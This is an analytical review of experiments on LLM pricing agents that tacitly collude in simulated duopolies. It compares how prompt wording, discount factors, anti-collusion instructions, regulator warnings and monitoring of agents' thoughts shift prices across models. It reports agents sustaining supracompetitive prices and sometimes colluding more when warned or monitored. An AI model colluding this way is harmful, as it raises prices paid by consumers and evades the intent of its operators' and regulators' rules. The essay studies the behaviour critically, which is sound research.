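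The patient agents erred in the other direction, by pricing too high. At 2.312 each earns about 23.9, barely more than at the Nash price and far less than the 33.75 available at 1.925. In the mixed pair, both agents must have charged close to 2.00 to satisfy the stopping rule. A myopic agent facing that price could have raised its profit for the period by about 30 percent by cutting its own price to 1.69. So the number strongly affected GPT-5-mini's prices, but mostly not in ways that the stated goal would justify.

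### Why the results differ

The strength of the instruction is the most convincing explanation for the contrast between P3 and the DeepSeek experiment. P3 is compatible with almost any discount factor below 1, while a discount factor of 0 is as far below the threshold as possible. An agent that understood both instructions perfectly could keep its price under P3 but would have to lower it with a discount factor of 0, and prices followed this pattern in the two experiments.

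The strength of an instruction may not fully explain its effect, however. Tran and Yu gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B a goal in which only the current period counts, which is as strong an instruction as a δ of 0. The model followed a rival's price cut further down than a firm maximising current profit would, as it had under a long-run goal. This result concerns reactions to price cuts, not the level of prices, but it suggests that a model can seem patient for reasons that an instruction about the future does not affect.

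The choice of model also matters. The same two numbers changed GPT-5-mini's prices much more than those of DeepSeek's model. Both models reason at length before answering, which may help them connect a horizon to a price. GPT-5.2, which retaliated only under a long-run goal, is also a reasoning model. GPT-4 does not reason at length before answering, and neither did Qwen3-32B as Tran and Yu used it. This pattern is only suggestive, because each team also used its own prompt.

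Stating a discount factor as a number may affect an agent differently from describing the same preference in ordinary words. "Discount factor" is a technical term, and much of what economists write about it concerns whether firms can collude. A model might reproduce the association of a high δ with high prices, and of a δ of 0 with competition, without working out its own incentives. Keppo and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether their agents reason or retrieve. Their preliminary tests used unfamiliar market parameters to guard against memorised answers, but their repeated games use the standard parameters from the Q-learning literature, including a discount factor of 0.95.

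The amount of data explains little, since the experiments had similar numbers of runs and agents in both saw up to 100 periods of history. One weakness of the P3 comparison is that it relies on P2 runs from more than a year earlier. Fish and colleagues' description of their prompt formats also doesn't make clear whether P3 was in the system prompt or the user message. The starting prices may matter more. P2 prices were already moderate, and nobody added a discounting instruction to P1, where prices were near the monopoly level and had further to fall.

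An experiment could separate these explanations by varying only the sentence about the future within each of two models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning. All runs would use the same prompt template and last 300 periods with no early stopping. Some agents would get P3's mild preference, others a plain statement that profit after this period is worth nothing, and the rest a numerical δ of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.95. If the explanation is the strength of the wording, the plain statement should lower prices as much as a δ of 0 does. If it is the technical term, only the number should lower them. If it is the model, the same sentence should change one model's prices but not the other's. The intermediate values would show whether prices change near the thresholds, as incentives imply, or fall gradually as δ falls.

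### Whether this is framing at all

Strictly, a framing effect is a change in behaviour that occurs when the description of a problem changes but the problem itself stays the same. The difference between P1 and P2 is at least close to a framing effect, since both prompts set the same goal. A discount factor is part of the goal, so changing it changes the problem. An agent that lowers its price when told that future profit is worthless is following instructions.

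Tran and Yu varied the weight on future profit through the training reward, without changing the prompt's wording. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit against a rival that copied its last price. When the reward for each price included later profits, discounted at 0.9 per period, the model learned to charge the monopoly price. When the reward included only the current period's profit, it learned to undercut down to the Nash price. But when the model trained against copies of itself, it ended up near the Nash price with either reward. So even changing the objective itself affects prices only if the agent's experience gives it a reason to be patient.

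One way to apply the distinction is to work out the price the new goal implies and attribute only the remaining difference to framing. Two myopic DeepSeek agents charged 1.472, almost exactly the Nash price, so there is no difference left to attribute. Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.046 when the goal implied 1.473, and that gap of 0.43 comes from how the model interpreted the instruction. Under P3, the goal did not require a price change and none occurred, but the extra talk of price wars, if real, would be an effect of wording.

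A cleaner test would state the same goal in two prompts. One would give the agent a discount factor of 0.95, and the other would tell it to value all profit equally in a market that has a 5 percent chance of closing after each period. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected profit, so any consistent difference in price between the prompts would be a framing effect.

The calculation is less informative about patient agents, because their goal is compatible with any price from the Nash price to the monopoly price. P1 and P2 both ask for long-run profit, so the low and high prices are both consistent with the instruction. This may be why small differences in wording can matter so much for these agents, since the goal doesn't determine the price and something else in the prompt can.

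## The comparison repeated on other models

GPT-4 agents charged more under P1 than under P2, and more than the Nash price under both. The first result could hold on another model where the second fails. Keppo and colleagues were referring to the second when they described language-model agents as colluding "robustly across prompt variations".

Both findings come from GPT-4 runs in December 2023 and January 2024. Three later experiments offer evidence on whether newer models behave the same way, but only Garra used both original prompts. Fish and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2 with P1 only. Lee and Park (2026) compared two prompts of their own on nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

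### The original prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1

Garra needed a baseline for experiments on regulation and could not afford to run them on GPT-4. The other candidates included Gemma-3-27B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of DeepSeek. Like Fish and colleagues, Garra first checked whether a model could price sensibly as the only seller, because a model that couldn't would be a poor test of competition. DeepSeek-V3 failed this check and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed. All the experiments cost roughly $100 in total.

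The market, the prompts, the two note files and the length of 300 periods were the same as in the GPT-4 experiment. Garra ran each prompt 21 times, seven at each of the three currency scales, and averaged each run over its last 50 periods. P1 again led to higher prices (p = 0.00006) and higher total profit (p = 0.00005).

The levels were much lower than GPT-4's, however:

| Prompt | Runs above the Nash price | Runs above the monopoly price |
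|---|---|---|
| P1 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| P2 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 0 of 21 |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the average P2 price was below the Nash price, so that prompt did not produce supracompetitive pricing on average. The first GPT-4 finding therefore held on this model, but the second did not.

Garra reports average prices of 1.730 under P1 and 1.398 under P2 for the seven runs per prompt at a currency scale of 1. This subset may slightly overstate P1's average price, because all seven of its P1 runs ended above the Nash price, compared with nine of the other 14. But Garra found no significant difference between the currency scales, and a split like this could easily be due to chance.

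Profit-seeking agents that settle below the Nash price have little incentive to raise their prices alone, even though both could earn more at the Nash price. Two firms that each charge 1.398 earn about 19.0 per period, roughly 15 percent less than at the Nash price. If one of them raises its price alone, its best choice is 1.44, which increases its profit by less than 1 percent. An agent that tries a slightly higher price therefore sees almost no benefit in its data, while its prompt every period includes the P2 prefix, which states that lower prices sell more.

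Garra describes the prompt effect as weaker than in the original. That is true of the price levels, but it isn't clear that the gap between the prompts shrank. The gap was 0.33 in the seven-run subset, compared with somewhat over 0.2 for GPT-4. The subset's p-value (0.0105) implies a standard error of about 0.11, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.6. Prices clearly changed under both prompts. DeepSeek's P1 agents charged about as much as GPT-4's P2 agents, which averaged 1.689, so switching the model moved prices by roughly as much as switching the prompt did.

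Garra did not rerun GPT-4 in the same program, so any difference between the two teams' code would look like a difference between the models. This matters when comparing levels across models, but much less when comparing P1 with P2, because both ran on the same code.

### GPT-5.2 with P1 only

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of GPT-5.2 agents, again for 300 periods. OpenAI had released the model two months earlier, and they set it to a "high" level of reasoning effort. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.19 per firm. Fish and colleagues describe both as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels. In terms of the collusion index, the profit corresponds to

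Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43.

The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, but if both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal, whether between runs, between the two firms or from one period to the next. The median price was lower than the average, at 1.72, while the median profit was higher, at 29.19. This suggests a few unusual runs, possibly with prices too high to be profitable.

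GPT-5.2 still prices above the competitive level, which is all that Fish and colleagues set out to show. But its P1 agents were less successful at this than GPT-4's, and they earned slightly less than even GPT-4's P2 agents, which averaged 28.62.

Without a P2 result for GPT-5.2, we can't tell whether the newer model is less sensitive to P1's wording than GPT-4. If GPT-5.2 also averaged 1.79 under P2, the prompt effect would have disappeared. If it averaged 1.50, the effect would be at least as large as it was for GPT-4. Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 markets don't provide a P2 result, because those agents also had P1.

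Even the change in level has more than one possible cause, because Fish and colleagues moved P1 into the system prompt for GPT-5.2, and they describe these runs as using a different memory architecture.

### Two new prompts on nine models

Lee and Park mainly wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals collusion, but they also report pricing results by prompt. Prompt A instructs the agent to maximise long-run cumulative profit and to think about how today's price affects the future. Prompt B adds one sentence to this, a reminder that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers.

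Prompts A and B make a cleaner comparison than P1 and P2, which differ in several ways at once. Lee and Park tested only one of those differences. Unlike P2, Prompt B doesn't invite risky or aggressive prices, and Prompt A lacks P1's warning about undermining profitability.

The agents also had much less information than in the GPT-4 experiment. The printed prompts include each agent's own last price, its competitors' last prices and its cumulative profit, but no notes from earlier periods, sales figures or cost per unit. Lee and Park averaged profit over all 300 periods instead of the last 50, so early mistakes count towards the score.

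They ran each model three times per prompt in three-firm markets, and six or ten times in total in two-firm markets. The table shows the average collusion index, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Three firms, A | Three firms, B | A minus B | Two firms, A | Two firms, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.406 (0.69) | 0.312 (0.15) | 0.094 | 1.042 (0.12) | 0.913 (0.22) | 0.129 |
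| GPT-5 | 0.384 (0.45) | 0.157 (0.07) | 0.227 | 0.660 (0.17) | 0.462 (0.04) | 0.198 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.016 (0.13) | 0.354 (0.43) | −0.338 | 0.720 (0.46) | 0.021 (0.33) | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.176 (0.02) | 0.016 (0.20) | 0.160 | 0.283 (0.06) | 0.079 (0.06) | 0.204 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.522 (0.07) | −0.574 (0.01) | 0.052 | 0.248 (0.21) | −0.844 (0.25) | 1.092 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.582 (0.01) | −0.588 (0.01) | 0.006 | −1.033 (0.32) | −1.235 (0.11) | 0.202 |
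| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.531 (0.09) | −0.836 (0.14) | 0.305 | −0.596 (0.41) | −1.034 (0.08) | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.083 (0.18) | −2.062 (0.02) | 0.979 | −1.298 (0.02) | −3.094 (0.15) | 1.796 |
| Gemma 9B | not run | not run | – | −0.410 (0.48) | −1.364 (0.16) | 0.954 |

With two firms, all nine models scored higher under Prompt A. With three firms, seven of eight did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. If the extra sentence had no effect, each model would be equally likely to score higher under either prompt. All nine would then score higher under the same prompt only once in 256 experiments, and at least seven of eight would do so about 7 percent of the time. The models are not fully independent, since three are Qwen models and two are Claude models. Still, this agreement is the study's best evidence that a single sentence about undercutting makes agents less collusive across many models.

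Calling the weaker models "less collusive" understates how badly they performed. In the three-firm market, a score of about −1 means that the firms earn nothing, so Llama's agents were losing money under Prompt A and lost much more under Prompt B. Four of the five open-weight models in that market earned less than the Nash profit under both prompts. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly to avoid this problem, because it was the only one of five models to find the monopoly price in every trial as a lone seller. Several of Lee and Park's models would probably have failed that test. But an agent that doesn't know its costs can hardly be expected to cover them, so the poor results may be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

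#### A problem with the two-firm scores

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 1.042 under Prompt A. A score above 1 means that the two firms earned more than the monopoly profit, which is impossible. The benchmarks seem to be wrong. Lee and Park give a Nash profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316 per firm, but their stated market parameters imply 0.223 and 0.337. These values match the 22.29 and 33.75 in the GPT-4 experiment, which uses a scale 100 times larger. Putting the correct prices into a demand formula with μ = 1 instead of 0.25 produces Lee and Park's figures.

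If the scores rest on the printed benchmarks, the correction is

corrected Δ ≈ 1.16 × printed Δ − 0.35.

With the correction, Sonnet's 1.042 becomes 0.86, and GPT-5's two scores become 0.42 and 0.19. Mistral's scores, both slightly positive as printed, become −0.02 and −0.26. The correction widens every gap between prompts by 16 percent without changing which prompt scored higher, but it casts doubt on which models priced above the Nash level.

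The temperature setting used for GPT-5, which controls how random the model's answers are, is also uncertain. Lee and Park report a temperature of 0.7 for all models, but Lee notes in the separate four-firm study that GPT-5 models reject any temperature other than 1.

### What three runs can detect

In the three-firm experiment, Lee and Park report no significant difference between prompts for any of the models they call frontier models (GPT-5 and the two Claude models), with all p-values above 0.46. They discuss these results under a heading that mentions "prompt robustness", but three runs per prompt are too few to show that the models are robust to the wording.

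Take Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.406 under Prompt A and 0.312 under Prompt B. The standard deviations between runs were 0.69 and 0.15, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.69²/3 + 0.15²/3) ≈ 0.41.

The usual threshold of about two standard errors assumes a large experiment. Here the test has to estimate the spread of results from only three runs per prompt, and this extra uncertainty raises the threshold to about four standard errors. The smallest difference that would count as significant is therefore about

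4.0 × 0.41 ≈ 1.6.

Perfect competition and full collusion are only 1 apart on this scale. With Prompt A at 0.406, Prompt B would have had to average about −1.2 for the difference to be significant, and at that level the firms sell at a loss. With this much variation, even a prompt that moved Sonnet from full collusion to perfect competition would not have produced a significant result. A true difference of 1.6 would still go undetected about four times in ten.

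The same calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.5 to 1.7 for Sonnet's prompt effect. The interval includes both zero and an effect as large as Llama's 0.979, which Lee and Park count as significant.

The number of runs needed can be estimated by working backwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5 percent significance level, one needs roughly

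runs per prompt = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69² + 0.15²) / d².

Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 98 runs per prompt. GPT-5 varied less between runs, so 32 runs per prompt would be enough to detect a true difference of 0.227, the size observed.

#### Why the runs vary so much

A standard deviation of 0.69 on a scale that ends at 1 suggests the runs did not cluster around their average. For example, two runs at 0.80 and one at −0.39 would give Sonnet's figures almost exactly. Several similar splits appeared in Lee's experiment, which had 20 runs per condition. Half of the markets run by DeepSeek's agents settled near the Nash price, and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2.

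When outcomes split like this, an apparent prompt effect in three runs per prompt can easily be due to chance. If a model's runs were equally likely to end in collusion or competition under either prompt, one prompt would still have at least two more collusive runs than the other in 22 percent of such experiments.

This could explain the reversal in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model scored 0.338 higher under Prompt B with three firms, but 0.699 higher under Prompt A with two. The printed averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.3 for the three-firm difference. This is lower than 0.46, the minimum Lee and Park report across all three frontier models, but still far from significant.

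In the three-firm market, Lee and Park report p-values of 0.010 for Llama and 0.044 for Qwen-2.5 7B. A standard correction for testing eight models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and neither result meets it. Llama's effect is still convincing because it also appears in the two-firm market, where it is nearly twice as large.

Even for GPT-4, the evidence that P1 and P2 led to different prices was weaker in an experiment with fewer runs. The main experiment had 21 runs per prompt, and the price difference had a p-value below 0.00001. Fish and colleagues also tested a market in which one firm had a better product, with 12 runs per prompt. P1 agents again charged more, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The smaller sample may not be the only reason, since the unequal products may also have weakened the effect.

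A small experiment can be informative if the effect is large and the runs are consistent. Garra's subset showed a difference with seven runs per prompt. But an experiment of that size is much better at confirming a large effect than at ruling one out.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive to wording

Lee and Park's two-firm results suggest that newer models are less sensitive to the prompt, with some exceptions. The gap between prompts was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.20 for GPT-5, but about 1 or more for Gemma, Llama and Qwen-2.5 14B. However, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is as recent as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had a gap of 0.70, and the much older and smaller Mistral 7B had about the same gap as GPT-5. The open-weight models are older and mostly very small, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

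The collusion index exaggerates the contrast too, because it changes little with price near the monopoly level. In the two-firm market, if both firms cut their prices by 0.125, the index falls by 0.10 when they start at the monopoly price and by 0.48 when they start at the Nash price. Two models could therefore change their prices by the same amount in response to Prompt B and appear to differ about fivefold in sensitivity. Average prices under each prompt would be more useful here than the index, because they would show how much each model's prices changed.

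DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest case against a general decline in prompt sensitivity. It is about two years newer than the version of GPT-4 that Fish and colleagues used, and its prices still depended strongly on the choice between P1 and P2. It is still unknown whether sensitivity tends to rise or fall as models improve, because no team has tested the same two prompts on a series of models with enough runs for each.

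Work from late 2026 adds evidence on price levels but does not fill this gap. Lee gave four inexpensive models the same shortened version of P1, in markets with four firms. Over the last 50 periods, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek's model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. Changing the model alone moved the index across most of the range from competition to monopoly.

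Claude Haiku 4.5's results in Lee's study and in Lee and Park's are hard to reconcile. It scored 0.79 with four firms in Lee's study and no more than 0.354 with three firms in Lee and Park's, although collusion should be harder with more firms. Lee's agents had much more information, and Lee and Park's scores include the early periods. Either difference could matter, and together they seem to have affected the scores more than the sentence that separates Prompt A from Prompt B.

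Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested some of these surrounding features. They started with Gemini 3 Flash agents modelled on those in the GPT-4 experiment, which again priced close to the monopoly level. They then changed what the agents could see, with five runs for each variant. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the period-by-period history with a summary each roughly halved a price-based collusion index. Asking the agents to choose a price from a fixed list left prices near the monopoly level.

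Bichler and colleagues also ran a few single markets with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The firms sold identical products, for which textbook theory predicts prices close to cost. Two agents with medium reasoning alternately raised and undercut a high price, and the market price averaged 0.29 near the end of the run, when the ceiling was 0.36. A single run shows that high prices are possible with this model, but not how often they occur.

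The information results complicate attempts to repeat the P1 and P2 comparison. An agent that cannot see the competitor's price has no direct way to act on P2's reminder about undercutting. If a team gave newer models the original prompts but not the competitor's price, and found no gap between P1 and P2, the cause could be the missing information rather than the models being less sensitive to wording.

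## Instructions not to collude

P1 and P2 lead to different prices, though neither mentions collusion. If wording matters this much, a firm or regulator might hope to prevent collusion with an anti-collusion instruction, a sentence in the prompt telling the agent not to collude. Three teams have tested similar instructions in the standard two-firm market. Prices were 29 percent below the Nash price in one experiment, 29 percent above it in another, and about 7 percent above it in the third.

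An agent that maximises its own profit without colluding charges the Nash price, about 1.473, so the two goals don't conflict. The instruction works as intended if it moves prices to about that level, and fails if they stay well above it or fall far below it.

### The wording of each instruction

Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid tacit collusion without specifying how. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, asked agents to maximize long-run profit and added that it was "imperative that you avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". They gave a reason, to maintain a competitive market, but also didn't specify how to avoid collusion.

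Garra used a warning instead of a prohibition, telling agents that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained supracompetitive pricing may trigger intervention or penalties. The warning never mentions collusion, and it is the only one of the three instructions that describes the problem in terms of prices. But the agents don't know the Nash price, so they can't tell exactly which prices are supracompetitive.

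| Study | Model and agents | Runs | Price without | Price with | Distance from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, two patient | 5 | 2.312 | 1.044 | −0.43 |
| | GPT-5-mini, two myopic | 5 | 1.046 | 1.033 | −0.44 |
| | GPT-5-mini, one patient, one myopic | 5 | 1.999 | 1.052 | −0.42 |
| | GPT-5-mini, one high-data, one low-data | 5 | 2.087 | 1.444 | −0.03 |
| Riemer and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 1.669 | 1.900 | +0.43 |
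| | GPT-5.4 | 20 | 1.554 | 1.474 | 0.00 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 7 | 1.730 | 1.582 | +0.11 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 7 | 1.398 | 1.453 | −0.02 |

All four of Keppo and colleagues' results come from GPT-5-mini. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without an anti-collusion instruction, so it is unknown whether that model's price of 1.801 would also have collapsed.

### Why a price near cost is not healthy competition

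When told not to collude, patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.044 for a product that costs 1 to make, almost exactly what the myopic agents charged without that instruction. In both cases, either firm could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price. Doing so would not be collusion, because it requires no cooperation from the rival. An agent that passes up this opportunity is not maximising profit, although its prompt still includes an instruction to do so.

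Customers benefit from such low prices while they last. But profit in this market excludes fixed costs such as rent and salaries, and few firms could cover those with a margin of four cents per dollar of production cost. Keppo and colleagues call the instruction "remarkably effective", but also note that firms may have no incentive to add it and that regulators may be unable to verify that they did. Firms have another reason to leave it out, because prices this low would cost them about 90 percent of the profit they could earn by competing normally.

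GPT-5-mini may have treated any comfortable margin as a sign of collusion and a very low price as the safest way to obey the instruction. Or the word "collusion" may have cued it to compete hard, as a discount factor of 0 seems to have cued the myopic agents.

The one exception in the table is the pair in which Keppo and colleagues matched a fully informed agent with a low-data agent, which sees its own prices, sales and profits but not its rival's prices. When both were told not to collude, the average price was 1.444, only 2 percent below Nash. If GPT-5-mini obeyed by immediately pricing at cost, the low-data agent could have done so too, because it knows its cost. It seems more likely that the other pairs reached 1.04 by repeatedly undercutting each other, which is difficult for an agent that can't see its rival's price. This inference rests on five runs, and the price paths of individual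 runs would be a better test of it.

### A small model that charged more

Riemer and colleagues ran most of their experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the 32B model. They changed only the system prompt and ran 20 markets of 300 periods with each version. Their default prompt included the long-run profit goal that P1 and P2 share but omitted the endings that distinguish them. The agents kept no notes. Each market began with one round of prices drawn at random within 5 cents of the Nash price, so that the researchers could see whether the agents drifted away from competitive pricing.

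The table shows averages over all 300 periods, with 95 percent confidence intervals for price and the collusion index. The cartel description and the threat of penalties are added to the instruction to avoid collusion.

| Prompt | 7B: price | 7B: index (Δ) | 7B: units sold | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: index (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit (default) | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 43.5 | 1.554 ± 0.068 | 0.202 ± 0.160 |
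| Default, with a hint to cooperate | 1.660 ± 0.079 | 0.323 ± 0.113 | 43.4 | – | – |
| Default, with an order to collude | 1.782 ± 0.075 | 0.611 ± 0.095 | 41.5 | – | – |
| Default, avoid collusion | 1.900 ± 0.183 | 0.188 ± 0.283 | 34.8 | 1.474 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.041 |
| Avoid collusion, with a cartel description | 2.068 ± 0.209 | 0.013 ± 0.350 | 28.8 | 1.474 ± 0.014 | 0.001 ± 0.039 |
| Avoid collusion, with a threat of penalties | 1.957 ± 0.188 | 0.211 ± 0.269 | 33.8 | 1.474 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.042 |
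| Minimise the market price | 1.318 ± 0.067 | −0.636 ± 0.278 | 48.2 | – | – |
| Minimise profit | 1.284 ± 0.299 | −1.790 ± 0.170 | 43.9 | – | – |
| Maximise demand | 1.839 ± 0.200 | 0.032 ± 0.290 | 35.9 | – | – |

#### Ordering the agents to collude

The instruction to collude states that the agent must raise prices at the same time as its competitor, and that cutting its price when the competitor raises its own may look like a defection. The instruction increased the collusion index by 38 percent, from 0.442 to 0.611, but increased profit by only 8 percent, from 27.36 to 29.47. The increase in the index is about twice its standard error, so 20 runs were barely enough to detect it.

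A softer version, which described cooperation on prices as often important and included a warning about a pricing war, did not raise prices or profits. Even with a direct order, this model's profits stayed well below the monopoly level, which GPT-4 agents with P1 came close to without one.

#### Ordering the agents not to collude

With a prompt to avoid collusion, the 7B agents' average price rose to 1.900, close to the monopoly price of 1.925. In their conference slides, Riemer and colleagues say that prompts meant to deter collusion either have little effect or raise prices to about the monopoly level.

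The average price is misleading, however. Two firms that both charged 1.900 throughout would each earn 33.7 per period, but these agents earned 24.4. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.39, which is almost as large as the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Under the default prompt it was 0.15. Ten runs at 1.50 and ten at 2.30, for example, would roughly reproduce the reported price, profit and spread with no run near the monopoly price.

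The instruction therefore seems to have made pricing more erratic, not more collusive. Riemer and colleagues largely accept this. They call the lower profit index a "red herring" because customers pay more, and they describe the agents as less rational. But they also conclude that tacit collusion persists when the prompt forbids it. That is harder to defend because, although the average price is clearly supracompetitive, the confidence interval for the profit index runs from about −0.10 to 0.47, which includes the competitive value of 0.

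The cartel description, taken from Wikipedia, lists what a cartel must do to succeed, including monitoring its members and punishing those who break the agreement. An agent could read this as advice on how to collude. The average price was higher still, at 2.068, but the difference from 1.900 could be due to chance, and profits fell to about the Nash level.

Riemer and colleagues attribute the poor results of the longer prompts to "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their input grows. Context rot might explain the effect of the cartel description, which adds a long paragraph. It is a weak explanation for the effect of the plain instruction, which adds one sentence to a prompt already full of market data and accounts for more than half of the total price rise.

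#### Giving the agents other goals

The remaining prompts replace the profit goal, and their results suggest that the 7B model is not very good at setting prices. Agents told to minimise the market price still charged 32 percent above cost. Those told to minimise profit earned 1.79 per period, although each firm would lose about 50 if both gave the product away. Riemer and colleagues infer that the model has an implicit bias towards keeping profits positive, even when instructed otherwise.

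That explanation does not fit the agents told to maximise demand. They should have cut their prices as far as possible, but they charged 1.839 and sold 18 percent fewer units than agents told to maximise profit. They also earned less, which agents secretly protecting their profit would have avoided.

Tests with a single seller support the same conclusion. The model earned about 72 percent of the highest possible profit when its goal was profit, and 88 percent when its goal was demand. GPT-4, by contrast, passed a similar test in every trial.

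In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, and added the formula for profit. The two-firm price rose to 2.829, just under the ceiling of 2.89 stated in the prompt, and profit fell to a third of the Nash level. Since the market data were the same, the model must have been relying heavily on its associations with the ordinary words. This makes it hard to interpret the effect of adding the word "collusion".

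### GPT-5.4 stays at the Nash price

GPT-5.4 responded very differently to the same prompts. Its average price fell from 1.554 by default to 1.474 with each of the three anti-collusion prompts, almost exactly the Nash price. Riemer and colleagues conclude that such prompts can steer some models away from collusion more effectively than they can others.

The agents may have produced this seemingly ideal response simply by leaving their prices alone. Every market started within 5 cents of the Nash price, so an agent that never changed its price would get the same score. If each of the 20 markets had stayed at a single opening price for all 300 periods, the confidence interval would be about ±0.013, close to the actual intervals of ±0.014 and ±0.015.

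The experiment is good evidence that the instruction stopped GPT-5.4's prices from rising as they did under the default prompt, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 can find the competitive price by itself. Starting the agents at 1.90 would test whether it can, because an agent that keeps its starting price would then remain near the monopoly price.

### Warning the agents about a regulator

Garra's warning lowered P1 prices from 1.730 to 1.582. Six of the seven P1 runs still ended above the Nash price, compared with all seven without the warning. P2 prices rose slightly, from 1.398 to 1.453, so prices under both prompts moved closer to the Nash price, P1 from above and P2 from below. The gap between P1 and P2 prices shrank from 0.33 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.25).

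Garra concludes that a warning can make agents less sensitive to the prompt, but seven runs per prompt are too few to be confident of this. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.11 for the remaining gap, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.36 and still contains the original gap of 0.33. The fall in P1 prices is also only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs varied by similar amounts in all conditions.

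The warning influenced the agents' plans, some of which discuss antitrust compliance. P1 plans still emphasised stable prices that had been profitable. Garra also reports that sentences mentioning price wars fell from 1,610 to 503, but the experiment with the warning had only 14 runs, while the full baseline had 42. If the 1,610 sentences come from all 42 baseline runs, the rate barely changed, from 38 per run to 36.

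Riemer and colleagues tried similar warnings on the 7B model. They told agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both, to ensure that they were not colluding with competitors. The average price was 1.619 with behaviour monitoring, 1.716 with thought monitoring and 1.566 with both, compared with 1.669 under the default prompt. These effects are small, like Garra's, and only the fall with both kinds of monitoring is clearly larger than chance.

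Both the warnings and the prohibition contain a form of the word "collude", but only the prohibition raised this model's prices to 1.900, so the word alone can't explain the increase. The warnings only add a fact, whereas the prohibition adds a second goal and describes it as imperative. A small model may have difficulty combining that goal with a "top priority" of maximising profit.

Warnings can also increase collusion. When Riemer and colleagues combined the hint to cooperate with a warning that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts, the collusion index nearly doubled, from 0.323 to 0.621. They tested nine combinations of prompt and warning, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

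### A written ban in a market for quantities

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer prohibition in a different kind of market. Two firms decide how much to produce of two products, and the total quantity determines each product's price. Collusion means dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product. The researchers score it from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceed their levels in the Nash equilibrium.

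Adding a written "constitution" that forbids collusion and market division lowered the average score only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.02. Each average covers 90 runs, divided among three models and their three possible pairings. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 44 percent. When a program instead monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, the average score fell to 1.82 and the share of severe cases to 6 percent.

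GPT-5 Mini is the model whose prices collapsed in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Here, its average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the constitution. With 15 runs per condition, and assuming those runs varied about as much as the full set, the increase is 1.8 standard errors and could be noise. Still, there is no sign of the dramatic response that Keppo and colleagues found. The comparison is loose, because two firms can divide a market and still charge low prices. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the same constitution.

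In Garra's experiment, a penalty also worked better than a warning. The hidden penalty for overpricing brought P1 prices down to 1.508, compared with 1.582 for the warning. But when Riemer and colleagues had a second agent fine the firms, the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. Those fines took about 4 percent of profits, which may have been too little to matter.

### Why the instructions had such different effects

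The clearest evidence concerns the choice of model. Riemer and colleagues tested the 7B model and GPT-5.4 with the same prompts in the same market, and the prohibition raised prices with one and lowered them with the other. The 7B model handled other goals badly, so limited ability is a plausible reason for its result.

But ability can't fully explain the results. GPT-5-mini is much more capable than the 7B model, but when given Keppo and colleagues' instruction, it missed the Nash price by just as much in the opposite direction. The same model showed no comparable response to the constitution in the quantity market.

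Small differences in the wording of a prohibition seem to matter less than the choice of model. Adding a cartel description or a threat of penalties made no difference to GPT-5.4 and no clear difference to the 7B model. But nobody has tried Keppo and colleagues' instruction on GPT-5.4, or Riemer and colleagues' sentence on GPT-5-mini. Part of the gap between those two models could therefore come from the wording, the different opening prices, or the plans that Keppo and colleagues' agents carried from one period to the next.

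It may be just as important that the agents in the three price experiments aren't told how a firm that isn't colluding should set its price, and don't have the demand formula they would need to calculate the Nash price. A very low price, an unchanged price and an erratic one can all look like attempts to avoid collusion.

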